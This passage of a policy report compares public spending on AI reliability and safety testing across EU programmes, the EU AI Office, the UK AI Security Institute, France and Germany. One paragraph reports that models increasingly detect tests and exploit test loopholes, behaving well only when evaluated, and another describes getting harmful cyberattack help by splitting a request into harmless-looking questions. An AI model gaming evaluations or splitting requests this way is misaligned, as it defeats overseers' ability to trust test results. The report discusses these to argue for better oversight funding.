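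TURING is a mixed case. Its researchers are building generative models that follow the laws of physics when simulating turbulence or the weather, for example. They also want the models to handle uncertainty, which would help an engineer at a nuclear plant decide when to distrust a prediction. However, the main product is a new set of models, and a more accurate weather model would count as a success even if nobody learned anything general about why AI models fail.

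The other three also combine work on reliability with AI development. AIXPERT is building a platform to make different AI models easier to explain, and HumAIne is designing systems in which people and AI work together. EXTRA-BRAIN is developing neural networks that imitate features of the brain, partly so that they can learn from a few examples and use less energy. It also aims to make them explainable, but much of the work would be worth funding even without any benefit to reliability.

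Only two of the six projects, TRUMAN and FAITH, are mainly about reliability. HaDEA chose the six for an event on robust and trustworthy AI, so the proportion among ordinary AI grants is probably lower. The agency describes methods and planned trials but gives no measured results, such as how many attacks TRUMAN's defences stop. It also gives no budgets, so the projects can't be used to estimate how much money goes to reliability.

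### What earlier studies counted

Three studies have examined EU research funding for AI or digital technology more broadly. Eticas, which audits algorithms, conducted the first, covering the research programmes from 2007 to 2020. According to The Living Library's *How public money is shaping the future of AI*, Eticas found that the EU invested €10 billion in AI between 2014 and 2020, or 13.4% of all available funding.

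The Court of Auditors' figures for the same years add up to only about €1.8 billion. The auditors counted signed grants with AI terms in their titles, while Eticas analysed calls for proposals. The gap probably arises because a call can mention AI and still fund mostly other things, such as a transport project with one AI component. Both figures may be right, but a reliability share calculated from one can't be applied to the other.

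Eticas came closest to measuring attention to reliability. It found that 30.3% of AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics, according to *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI*, a summary by the European AI & Society Fund, which commissioned the study. This is a share of calls, not of money, and it includes calls that mention only privacy, even in a single sentence. The percentage is therefore likely to be well above the share of money that went to reliability research.

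Eticas also criticised the EU for treating these issues as separate areas of study instead of including them in all calls. This complaint is reasonable for privacy and ethics, since a project that handles patient data should protect it whatever its subject. But separate funding has advantages for reliability research. Researchers with their own budget can test systems that others built, and they have less reason to hide failures than a team that hopes to sell its product. The cost of a separate programme is also much easier to see.

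The Court of Auditors mainly wanted to know whether EU money had helped to build a European AI industry. It compared spending with the Commission's targets and examined ten finished projects to see what had become of their results. It also found that AI grants had led to fewer patent applications per €10 million than Horizon 2020 grants overall. From this it concluded that the EU needed more applied AI research that companies could sell.

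If the Commission followed that advice by rewarding patents and sales, reliability research would probably lose out. A study showing why a diagnostic model fails in some hospitals could save lives without producing anything to patent. The auditors recommended performance targets specific to AI, which could include measures of reliability, such as the number of public tests that outside researchers have reproduced.

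In the most recent study, *Putting money where your mouth is?*, Warso and Baumgartner (2025) grouped Horizon Europe projects by keyword, using data downloaded in September 2024. They found that AI, cybersecurity, connected devices, blockchain and quantum technology together had received €8.8 billion, or 24% of the money allocated by then. They also read the descriptions of the 25 most expensive projects in the programme's digital, industry and space section, and judged that only one was developing something that could directly benefit the public.

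Warso and Baumgartner asked whether the EU funds what people need or whatever technology is fashionable. They had no category for reliability, but their method could be adapted to include one. Researchers could search project descriptions for words such as "robustness" and "verification", then read a sample to remove projects that use the words loosely. Reading the sample would be important because a search for "robustness" would return both TRUMAN and TURING, although only TRUMAN is mainly about it.

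Since the years that Eticas studied, the Commission has started tagging AI projects in Horizon Europe, and it plans to collect information about results after projects end. Reliability researchers also have their own calls, under the topics on evaluating general-purpose models and resisting attacks, and the agents topic at least lists reliability among its aims. But the Commission still has no running total for reliability research.

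### Does every AI project include reliability work?

One could defend these figures by arguing that reliability needs little separate funding because the EU builds it into all the AI research it supports. Proposals go through an ethics review, and many calls ask for AI that is safe, robust or transparent. This argument has some merit, since developers know their own system best and it is usually cheaper to fix a weakness during design than after release. If every project spent a tenth of its budget on serious testing, the total would be far larger than any dedicated reliability programme.

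Whether projects do so depends on what the EU requires of them. The European AI & Society Fund describes the ethics review as rigorous, even though fewer than a third of the AI funding calls in the Eticas study mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. Reviewers can object to a plan that would misuse patient records, but the call determines what the researchers are paid to find out. A team that has promised a faster drug-discovery model will have little time or money left to study the model's rare failures.

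The technical requirements in the 2026 topics are fairly loose. The agents topic requires benchmarks and progress indicators, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate or name a test that every agent must pass. Projects "may" have their results checked in the EU's testing facilities, but they don't have to. A team could meet the requirements with a benchmark that suits its agent, although the experts who judge proposals might mark it down for choosing an easy one.

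The rules on ownership are much more precise. For the generative AI topic, the Commission checks who controls each member of a consortium. The consortium must then ensure that no company it passes money to is majority-owned from an ineligible country. Ownership is easier to check than reliability, and no single error rate would suit both a drug-discovery model and a telephone network. But the EU could require each team to set its own error limit in advance, report whether it met the limit and publish the failures it found.

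Without reporting of that kind, it is hard to know whether the existing requirements work. Eticas found that monitoring of EU projects focused on whether they had fulfilled their contracts rather than on their results. The Court of Auditors found that the Commission had not checked what happened to Horizon 2020 results after projects ended. A project could therefore promise a robust system, deliver the required report and close without the Commission learning how the system performed in use.

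The defence is even weaker for money not given as research grants. The auditors examined a scheme, launched in 2020, in which the EU invested in AI and blockchain companies through private fund managers. The managers did not have to describe the AI work they funded, report regularly on its risks or show that they could assess AI. The auditors chose 20 of the 155 companies at random and found substantial evidence of AI or blockchain innovation at only six. They also concluded that the Commission had no assurance that the companies would produce ethical AI, because nobody assessed this.

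Reliability research would still be needed even with strict checks on every grant. A consortium that tests its own factory robot learns mainly about that robot. Researchers need to compare many systems over several years to work out why a whole class of models becomes unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, or how to prove that a model will stay within set limits. Ordinary AI projects could help by sharing their models and recording their failures, but a company that hopes to sell its system has good reasons to do neither unless the grant requires it.

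## Public testing of AI models: the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

A company is less able to hide its model's failures if a public body can test the model. The European Commission's AI Office and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) do this for the most advanced general-purpose models. A few EU member states also have their own institutes, such as France's INESIA. The AI Office has strong legal powers but little money for testing. AISI has much more money, but without comparable powers it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

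### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and promotes the development and use of AI. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units. Two of them, "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", deal mainly with the law. The other four cover AI research and robotics, innovation policy, health, and "societal good". The office's total headcount is therefore a poor guide to how many people test models.

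In 2026, Commission Vice-President Virkkunen gave a breakdown of the AI Office's staff. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. The office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. "Most" could mean anything from just over 20 specialists to nearly the whole unit.

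The European Commission expects to hire about 40 more people in 2027 to enforce the AI Act, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The jobs are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so fewer than 40 of the new hires will be testers. The Commission may postpone or cancel the hiring, which depends on the EU's 2027 budget and the long-term budget that starts in 2028. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years.

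Only EU citizens can apply for jobs at the AI Office, which excludes most British and American specialists. Pay may also be a problem. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act, said in 2025 that national authorities needed "real experts" but were losing them to technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute. The AI Office recruits from much the same pool.

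### What the €9.08 million contract buys

The AI Office buys some of its testing expertise from outside through the €9.08 million contract that, according to BABL AI, is funded by the Digital Europe Programme. Five of the contract's six lots each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks such as discrimination. The sixth pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

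The European Commission's contract notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes similar work for all five risks. Contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and how capable it would have to be before the risk became serious. They then develop new tests for those abilities and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template, which should make it easier to compare assessments of different models.

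The office can order more demanding studies when it needs them. These include red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task. The contractors also brief the office regularly on new models, incidents and testing techniques.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. Three subcontractors will provide CBRN expertise and help with threat modelling and building the tests.

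SecureBio will supply tests it has already developed, including one on virology, and write new ones for threats the existing tests miss (SecureBio, 2026). It will also compare models' results with those of human experts, so that the AI Office can tell whether a specialist would do better than a model that scores 60% on a virology test. SecureBio already had a US government contract for biological tests, so the EU can start from existing work.

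A second consortium, led by the consultancy Technopolis Group, won the work on sociotechnical risks. It includes the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project started in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). FAR.AI's project also lasts three years. Three years is also the assumed duration of the other lots in the table.

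| Lot | Advertised value (€ million) | Per year (€ million) | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN risks | 1.80 | 0.60 | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2. Cyberattacks | 2.00 | 0.67 | Not identified |
| 3. Loss of control | 1.80 | 0.60 | Not identified |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | 1.20 | 0.40 | FAR.AI as subcontractor; leader not identified |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | 1.20 | 0.40 | Technopolis Group (leader), TNO, Algorithm Audit and others |
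| 6. Software for testing agents | 1.08 | 0.36 | Not identified |
| Total | 9.08 | 3.03 | |

These are advertised values, and the signed contracts may be worth less. At about €3 million a year, the contract can't pay for many large studies. The CBRN lot comes to €600,000 a year for six organisations, or an average of €100,000 each. That might pay for one full-time specialist at each organisation, with little left for the computing time and volunteers that an uplift study needs. The office will probably have to choose a few models and a few dangerous abilities to study in depth.

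### Testing for enforcement and research that improves systems

The contract pays for testing that supports enforcement. Suppose a tester finds that a model will help plan a cyberattack if the user splits the request into several harmless-looking questions. For enforcement, the AI Office needs a clear record of the failure and evidence that it happens repeatedly. It can then ask the provider to reduce the risk. A researcher trying to improve AI systems would want to know why the model's safety training missed split requests and whether a different kind of training would work for other models too, but the contract leaves those questions to the provider.

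FAR.AI calls its part of the work "technical safety research", which is partly right. Developing a better way to measure a model's knowledge of virology is reliability research, even if a regulator is the first to use it. But the contract also covers workshops, reporting templates and briefings, so most of the €9.08 million is closer to assurance than to research.

The new tests will be private to the Commission. This secrecy is useful because if developers can see the questions, they can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score will no longer show what the model can do in general. But outside researchers will not be able to reuse the tests or check them for mistakes. The AI Office could partly address this by publishing its methods and releasing old questions once it has replaced them.

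Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass the assessments for all five risks. More realistic scenarios may help only until models learn to recognise those too. A lasting solution probably requires research into how models detect tests and what they are computing when they do. None of the six lots is specifically for this research, though its results would make all of them more useful.

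### Testing products before and after sale

The EU spends more on its Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which cover agriculture, healthcare, manufacturing and cities. A company might use one to try out a weeding robot in a real field or a diagnostic tool with hospital equipment. The first Digital Europe work programme included €110 million for these facilities, about 12 times the value of the AI Office's contract. If member states matched that amount, the total would be about €220 million.

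These trials can show that a product is unreliable, and a developer who learns that its robot damages wet crops will probably fix the robot before selling it. But the company normally decides what to test and has little reason to publish a bad result. The money therefore mainly supports product development rather than assurance.

The AI Act provides for separate Union testing structures that would help national authorities check whether AI systems already on the market comply with the law, and would give them independent technical advice. To prepare for this, the Commission offered €1.5 million for a pilot project in 2024 (European Commission, *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, 2024). The project has to develop test procedures, try them on some real systems, train inspectors, and contribute to the technical standards for high-risk AI.

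This pilot is clearly assurance, because the authorities decide what to test and can act on the results. Its budget is very small, and the €110 million for the companies' facilities is about 73 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because the larger sum pays for working facilities with expensive equipment and the smaller one only for a pilot. But inspectors will need more than a pilot to check medical devices, recruitment software and other high-risk products across 27 countries.

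The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's research centre plan to develop a platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026. Hospitals, power companies and public authorities will be able to use it to find out how well a model spots weaknesses in their computer systems. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the platform is for deciding whether a model suits a particular security task. Checking a model for compliance with the AI Act is a separate task that, the plan notes, requires different skills and resources. A budget that listed both under "AI testing" would overstate how much the EU spends on finding out whether models are safe.

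### The UK institute's money and people

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, the technology secretary at the time presented the institute's work as a condition for growth (Kyle, 2025). He argued that the UK's plans for AI would fail unless the country could reduce AI's risks.

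The most commonly quoted budget for the AI Security Institute (AISI) is £66 million a year, or about €75 million, but this figure dates from 2025 and may have changed since. The government also gives AISI priority access to public supercomputers, which the budget figure may not include. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, probably at least twice as many as the AI Office's safety unit, though the UK has less than a sixth of the EU's population. Its chief scientist, research director and chief technology officer have all held senior jobs at leading AI companies.

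AISI also has a contract with an outside partner to research and test models' cyber and autonomous abilities, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* records that AISI commissioned an outside review of its methods for assessing risk for about £64,000. Such a review is a cheap way to look for mistakes in a test programme, and the AI Office could commission one without making its private tests public.

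Unlike the AI Office's contract, AISI's budget also pays for research grants. Its Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each for work such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

The larger programme is the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. AISI launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million, and new partners had raised the total to about £27 million by February 2026. The partners include other governments, charities and AI companies, so only part of the money comes from British taxpayers. Researchers outside the UK can apply, and under one proposal, EU member states would also contribute to the fund.

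The Alignment Project funds the kind of research that the AI Office's contract leaves out. Because AISI both tests models and awards grants, it can offer money to researchers who might explain a weakness that its testers keep finding in models from different companies. In the EU, the testers would have to persuade the officials who write Horizon Europe's work programmes to include the topic, and a new topic can take more than a year to become a funded project.

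### Comparing shares as well as sums

AISI's budget of £66 million a year is about 25 times the yearly value of the AI Office's contract, but the contract doesn't include the pay of the office's own staff. If each of the 40 people in the safety unit costs €100,000 a year, which is a rough guess, the unit costs €4 million a year. AISI's budget would then be about 11 times the combined cost of the unit and the contract, which is about €7 million.

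The UK might simply spend more on AI of every kind. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in the country's own AI capabilities, made up of £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister did not say over how many years. AISI's yearly budget would equal about 16% of the yearly investment if the government spread the money over four years, or about 4% if it spent it all in one.

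For the EU, the closest equivalent is EuroHPC's €4.1 billion of EU money for 2021–2027, or about €590 million a year. The AI Office's €7 million is about 1.2% of that. The UK's £1.6 billion leaves out some public supercomputers, so AISI's true share is lower, but probably still above 1.2%. For the share to fall that far, the UK would have to spend about £5.5 billion a year on AI capacity.

A fairer comparison would also include EU research grants, because AISI's budget pays for research. The two Horizon Europe calls of January 2026 might provide about €25 million for reliability research. Counting all of that in a single year would raise the EU's share to about 5.5%, above the lowest British estimate. But the British total could also reasonably include the reliability research that the country's ordinary research funders support. The UK therefore probably devotes a larger share to testing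 and reliability than the EU does, but the gap is smaller than the two testing budgets alone suggest.

### What the difference in money has bought

AISI's most valuable gain is access to models before their release. According to Hansard, the minister said it was one of only a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, before they came out. The institute used this access to look for risks while the company could still change the models. A regulator that finds a serious fault after release may have to ask for a recall.

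Ministers have an interest in praising their own institute, and the minister did not say what Anthropic changed as a result of the tests. Money only partly explains AISI's access to models. AISI started work before the AI Office and hired people the companies already knew and trusted. Companies may also find it easier to share a model with a body that can't fine them.

Other governments use AISI's published research. The European Commission cited AISI in its July 2026 action plan to show how fast models were improving at cyberattacks. The institute had found that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models can complete without help was doubling over months rather than years. Measuring this requires a set of tasks, an estimate of how long each takes a human expert, and results from many models over time. A regulator that tests one model for one case won't produce such a trend, but the AI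 Office could build one up by using the same tests on each new model.

AISI also provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, along with a Canadian research institute. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, nominated members of its advisory panel. The UK government paid an outside organisation £720,000 to find and recruit the experts, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025). That is less than the value of any one of the AI Office's six lots.

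The AI Office's contractors began work only in 2026, so it is too early to compare results directly. But the action plan acknowledges that most of the leading external bodies that test models before release are based outside the EU. The Commission calls it urgent to have some of this expertise within the Union.

### The AI Office's legal powers

Defenders of the EU's approach can answer such comparisons by pointing out that the AI Office doesn't need to rely on companies' goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies must now answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models, as Virkkunen explained to Müller. For models that pose systemic risks, the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn or recalled.

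AISI can do none of this. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). When a peer asked about binding regulatory functions in October 2025, Lloyd of Effra stressed the institute's scientific research into the most serious risks (Lloyd of Effra, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). A company in a dispute with the British government could stop sharing its models, and AISI would have to wait for their public release.

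The law can also make companies pay for some of the testing. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, providers of the riskiest models agree to use qualified independent evaluators and to give the AI Office the resulting reports. If this works well, the office could see far more test results than its €3 million a year would buy, and none of the extra cost would appear in a public budget.

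The AI Office's budget matters, though it isn't enough to judge the office by. Providers have an interest in choosing an evaluator who sets easy tests, so the office needs staff who can repeat a test or at least recognise a weak one. It also needs skilled staff to make use of its power to demand access to models. Getting access takes a legal request, but finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test could occupy a skilled team for months. The office needs to be able to prove that a model is dangerous, because a provider facing a fine of 3% of its turnover can afford good lawyers and experts to argue that it isn't.

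The Commission seems to accept that legal powers are not enough. In its action plan, it promises a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity for AI models, which must cover cybersecurity and could also cover biotechnology risks. The Commission expects the capacity to start work in 2027 (European Commission, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AI companies could use it as an independent European evaluator, and its findings would support the AI Office's enforcement.

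The plan's description of this capacity includes no budget and doesn't specify whether companies would pay for their tests. If companies paid most of the cost, the EU would spend less, but the evaluators would depend on the companies whose models they judge. Stable public funding would leave evaluators freer to report bad news and to study problems that no single company wants to pay for, such as how models recognise tests.

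## National spending in France, Germany and smaller member states

Member states can test AI models themselves without waiting for the EU's planned evaluation capacity. In January 2025 France announced INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, and set aside €36 million for it in the national AI strategy. The state had committed none of that money by the end of June 2025, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office. The same phase of the strategy had about €520 million for capacity, including computing power, skills training, chips and help for companies adopting AI.

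The French figures are unusually detailed because the auditors recorded what the state planned, committed and paid for each scheme. Most of the figures below for Germany, the Netherlands and Spain come from the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which describes individual programmes rather than whole national budgets.

### France's AI strategy

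Between 2018 and 2022, France's AI strategy concentrated on research. The government planned to spend €1.5 billion and committed a little under €1.3 billion. It committed €588 million to research (including computing equipment), €366 million to defence and security, €204 million to public administration and data, and €114 million to the economy. It had also planned €128 million for higher education but committed nothing.

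These figures are approximate. The Cour des comptes found that the officials in charge had not tracked the money rigorously and had great difficulty reconstructing the accounts afterwards. They struggled most to decide how much of the state's general funding to count as AI spending. The EU has the same problem because it has no common tag for AI spending.

In November 2021 the French government announced €1.5 billion of state money for the next phase, but the final budget for 2023–2025 was €1.06 billion, all from the state investment programme France 2030. By 30 June 2025 the state had committed €830 million and paid €289 million. The largest scheme, the AI Clusters, provides €360 million for nine research and teaching centres. The first commitments came three years after the announcement.

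The French Senate has put the cost of the strategy at €2.4 billion. That matches the total for the two phases only if the whole 2023–2025 budget is counted as a cost. By mid-2025, the state had committed about €2.1 billion.

The table groups the schemes of the 2023–2025 phase by purpose, with amounts in millions of euros. "Mixed" schemes could include reliability research but also pay for other work.

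| Category | Schemes | Planned | Committed by June 2025 | Paid by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Skills training, generative AI, computing, chips, AI in devices, business adoption and similar schemes | 520 | 382 | 188 |
| Mixed | AI Clusters, research chairs, the PEPR IA research programme, the DeepGreen software platform, testing facilities for four sectors | 499 | 447 | 101 |
| Assurance | INESIA | 36 | 0 | 0 |
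| Total | | 1,055 | 830 | 289 |

INESIA is the only scheme devoted mainly to finding out whether AI systems are reliable and secure, and it has 3.4% of the planned money. The true share for reliability is higher because some of the mixed money will also go to it. The most likely source is PEPR IA, a €73 million research programme. According to the OECD, it focuses on AI that needs fewer resources, robust distributed systems, and the mathematics behind AI. The mathematical theme would cover both reliability work, such as proving that a model's errors stay within a certain limit, and capability work, such as proving that a new training method is faster.

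Most of the mixed money goes to the AI Clusters, whose specialities include health, energy, industry and law. If a tenth of all the mixed money paid for reliability research, the total for reliability and assurance would be about €86 million, or 8% of the phase's funding. The tenth is a guess, but a quarter would raise the share to only 15%.

### French spending outside the strategy

The strategy covers only part of France's public spending on AI. France 2030 as a whole had committed an estimated €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024, about four times what the 2023–2025 phase had committed by mid-2025. The national research agency, ANR, has also given €340 million since 2018 to 720 AI projects outside the strategy, on subjects the researchers chose. Some of these projects probably concern reliability, but the Cour des comptes doesn't break down the sum by subject.

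Military spending is even harder to classify. The armed forces ministry has spent an average of €100 million a year on AI projects under its military planning law for 2019–2025. In September 2025 the army inaugurated Asgard, a classified supercomputer that cost €600 million, nearly 17 times INESIA's planned budget. These totals don't show how much, if any, of the money goes to testing, though the ministry may well test its AI systems thoroughly, since a weapon that misidentifies its target can also endanger its own side.

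Civilian researchers use Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. The state spent €40 million from the strategy on an extension that more than tripled the machine's computing power, yet demand for computing time is still more than five times what is available. The Cour des comptes attributes the growing demand in particular to the training and evaluation of large language models. Teams that evaluate models therefore benefit from capacity spending, but must compete for computing time with the teams that build them.

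A larger machine, Alice Recoque, is due by the end of 2026, with money from EuroHPC and France's separate cloud computing strategy. Adding its full cost to both French and EU totals would count part of the money twice.

### The €109 billion announced in Paris

These totals exclude the best-known French figure, the €109 billion announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Cour des comptes describes it as private investment over the coming years, mostly in data centres and computing for AI. *Souveraineté quand la France finance sa dépendance numérique*, an opinion piece on the website of AASSDN, an association of intelligence veterans, says most of the capital is foreign and names Emirati, Canadian and American investors. The writer is arguing against France's dependence on foreign technology, so the claim needs a better source.

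The French state has a direct interest in at least one large data centre project. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, is part of a joint venture with an Emirati investment fund and two major AI companies that plans to build what the Cour des comptes calls the largest AI campus in Europe, with a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. If the €109 billion includes this campus, it also includes some French public money, though Bpifrance's contribution is unknown. For the other projects, the figure is best treated as a private pledge.

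The €109 billion is about 45 times the Sénat's figure of €2.4 billion for the national strategy, so treating it as a budget would distort any comparison. The two kinds of money still appear together in political debate. In July 2026 the French deputy Antoine Valentin listed the €109 billion alongside €655 million of additional money from France 2030 in a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*.

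### New French money in 2025 and 2026

Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced the €655 million in June 2026, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). He presented it as a way to make France less dependent on foreign technology and said state services would begin using AI more widely. Maddyness, a news site about start-ups, also names France 2030 as the source of the money. The sum is more than 60% of the 2023–2025 budget. The money has been announced but not yet committed, and the share for reliability is unknown.

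The money comes during a third phase of the strategy, which the government launched in February 2025. One of its four priorities is trustworthy AI. However, the main sums that the Cour des comptes gives for the phase are for other purposes:

- €100 million for "Pionniers de l'IA", a call for ambitious AI applications in strategic industries
- €100 million for French cloud providers
- €70 million for computing capacity
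- €40 million for research and teaching chairs
- €25 million for chips and related software

None of the five measures is mainly about reliability, though the chairs could include some reliability research and a project under "Pionniers de l'IA" might have to test its own product. Much of the money is also not new. The cloud and computing sums were already in the separate cloud strategy, and the chairs are left over from the previous phase. Excluding the cloud, computing and chair funding leaves €125 million of the €335 million.

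In June 2026 the French government presented 28 new winners of the "Pionniers de l'IA" call, a capacity scheme it had opened nine months earlier (French government, 2026).

Valentin wrote that the post of national AI coordinator, who leads the strategy, was vacant for eight months, from July 2025 to March 2026. He cited the audit report for this, but the auditors published it in November 2025 and could not have known when the vacancy would end. If the dates are right, the vacancy began just after the auditors' cut-off for INESIA's budget, when the state had not yet decided who would manage the money.

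### Confiance.ai

France's best-known public programme on dependable industrial AI dates from the strategy's first phase. In July 2018 the government's Innovation Council chose two "grand challenges" in AI, one on improving medical diagnosis and the other on how to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them more reliable.

The reliability challenge paid for three kinds of work. Confiance.ai produced software tools for industrial companies. Prissma was a platform for research on the safety and security of autonomous transport. Afnor, the national standards body, coordinated an effort to get more companies onto the European and international committees that write AI standards. Confiance.ai fits the definition of reliability research, Afnor's work is assurance, and Prissma may include both.

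Confiance.ai has published more than 100 software components for trustworthy AI and, in October 2022, a white paper on AI in critical systems. A critical system is one whose failure could cause serious harm, such as the software that detects obstacles in front of a train. One component might warn the driver when the camera images differ too much from the training data. The Cour des comptes notes that the components are at different levels of maturity, so their number is a poor measure of their usefulness. Some may be ready for a factory, while others may be only prototypes.

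The programme's budget and full list of partners are unknown. According to the audit report, the state committed about €114 million to the economic part of the first phase. That money also covered the medical challenge, with 17 projects, and a dozen smaller AI competitions, so Confiance.ai, Prissma and the standards work together probably cost the state well under €114 million.

The government committed less than a third of the €390 million it had planned for this part of the strategy. Research got about a third more than planned. The cut was not necessarily aimed at reliability, because the budget also covered the medical challenge and the competitions.

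The reliability challenge also depended heavily on a few people. The Cour des comptes found that both grand challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that the records of funding and results had gaps. In the next phase, the scheme with the most similar purpose was DeepGreen, an €18.4 million open-source platform for trustworthy AI that runs on devices such as cars. The state had paid half of that sum by mid-2025, and the auditors said the platform's impact had yet to be assessed.

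The smaller competitions produced some evidence that industry needs this kind of work. A company or public body sponsored each one to solve a practical problem with AI. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate found that the sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously evaluated how robust it was for the intended use. The evidence is limited, since there were only about a dozen competitions and sponsors may have had other reasons for losing interest. But if the directorate is right, the state paid to develop AI that went unused for lack of testing.

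### INESIA

INESIA brings together four existing public bodies: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing; and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms for regulators. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly lead the institute.

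The institute's mandate is to promote safety, inclusiveness and trust in AI. In its 2025 press kit, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA*, the government's Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle called the institute a first in Europe. It was the first in the EU, but the UK had set up its own institute in 2023.

INESIA is not a separate legal entity, so its members presumably have to employ the staff and sign the contracts. This arrangement gives the new institute access to LNE's testing laboratories and ANSSI's security specialists, and it spared France a year or two of setting up an agency. But all four members have other duties, so ANSSI's experts, for example, may have to stop testing language models if hospitals come under cyberattack.

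The AI strategy's budget includes €36 million for INESIA, but in June 2025 the state had not yet chosen a body to manage the money. The state had gone five months without committing any of it, a short delay compared with the three years the strategy's AI Clusters waited. It may have committed some since then.

Until the money arrives, INESIA's members can pay for the work from their own budgets. Inria, for example, has led the development of a public ranking of how well language models handle the French language and culture. The cost of such work doesn't appear under INESIA, so the institute has more resources than its budget line shows. Those resources are still probably modest, since even if France spent the entire €36 million in one year, it would be less than half the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute.

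In an opinion on the 2026 budget, the Sénat recorded a funding increase mainly for the SGDSN, one of the two bodies that lead INESIA, to carry out the national cybersecurity strategy. It also judged that AI policy still fell short of France's strategic needs. With the extra money, the SGDSN might be able to spare more staff for INESIA, but the increase is meant for cybersecurity first.

The state will soon need more testing for its own use of AI. According to Valentin, the government plans to give all public employees a single AI assistant by the end of 2026. In 2023 the government's digital directorate tried out an assistant for staff who help citizens with public services. The Cour des comptes reports that the trial revealed critical weaknesses in the quality of the answers and in tracing their sources. Models have improved a lot since then, but wrong advice about a pension or a residence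 permit can still have serious consequences. INESIA's members could test the new assistant before millions of people depend on it.

France also has a leading part in EU AI testing. It was among the winners in all five EU calls for Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which start-ups can use free of charge. The French state has put €7.4 million into the four sector-specific facilities. France coordinates TestAI, the project preparing the Union testing structures.

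The Cour des comptes wants the state to rely more on private money for AI, especially for data centres and computing, but says the private sector's role may need to be limited in the governance of trustworthy AI. This division would suit reliability work well, because companies have good commercial reasons to build data centres but much weaker ones to pay for a public institute that might criticise their models.

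### Germany

Germany invests €50 million a year in a network of six AI research centres, according to the OECD. Five are regional centres, with one each in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen and North Rhine-Westphalia and one shared by Dresden and Leipzig. The sixth is the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

This works out at about €8.3 million a year per German centre. France's AI Clusters receive almost the same, about €8 million a year each if the state spreads the €360 million evenly over five years. The comparison is rough because companies also help fund the French clusters, and the German figure may not include all the money from the federal states. Still, the two countries appear to fund their main AI research centres at similar levels.

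The share of the €50 million that pays for reliability research is unknown. The centres' names refer to broad subjects such as the foundations of machine learning and large-scale data analysis. A mathematician at one centre might study how a model behaves with unfamiliar data while a colleague works on making the same model faster.

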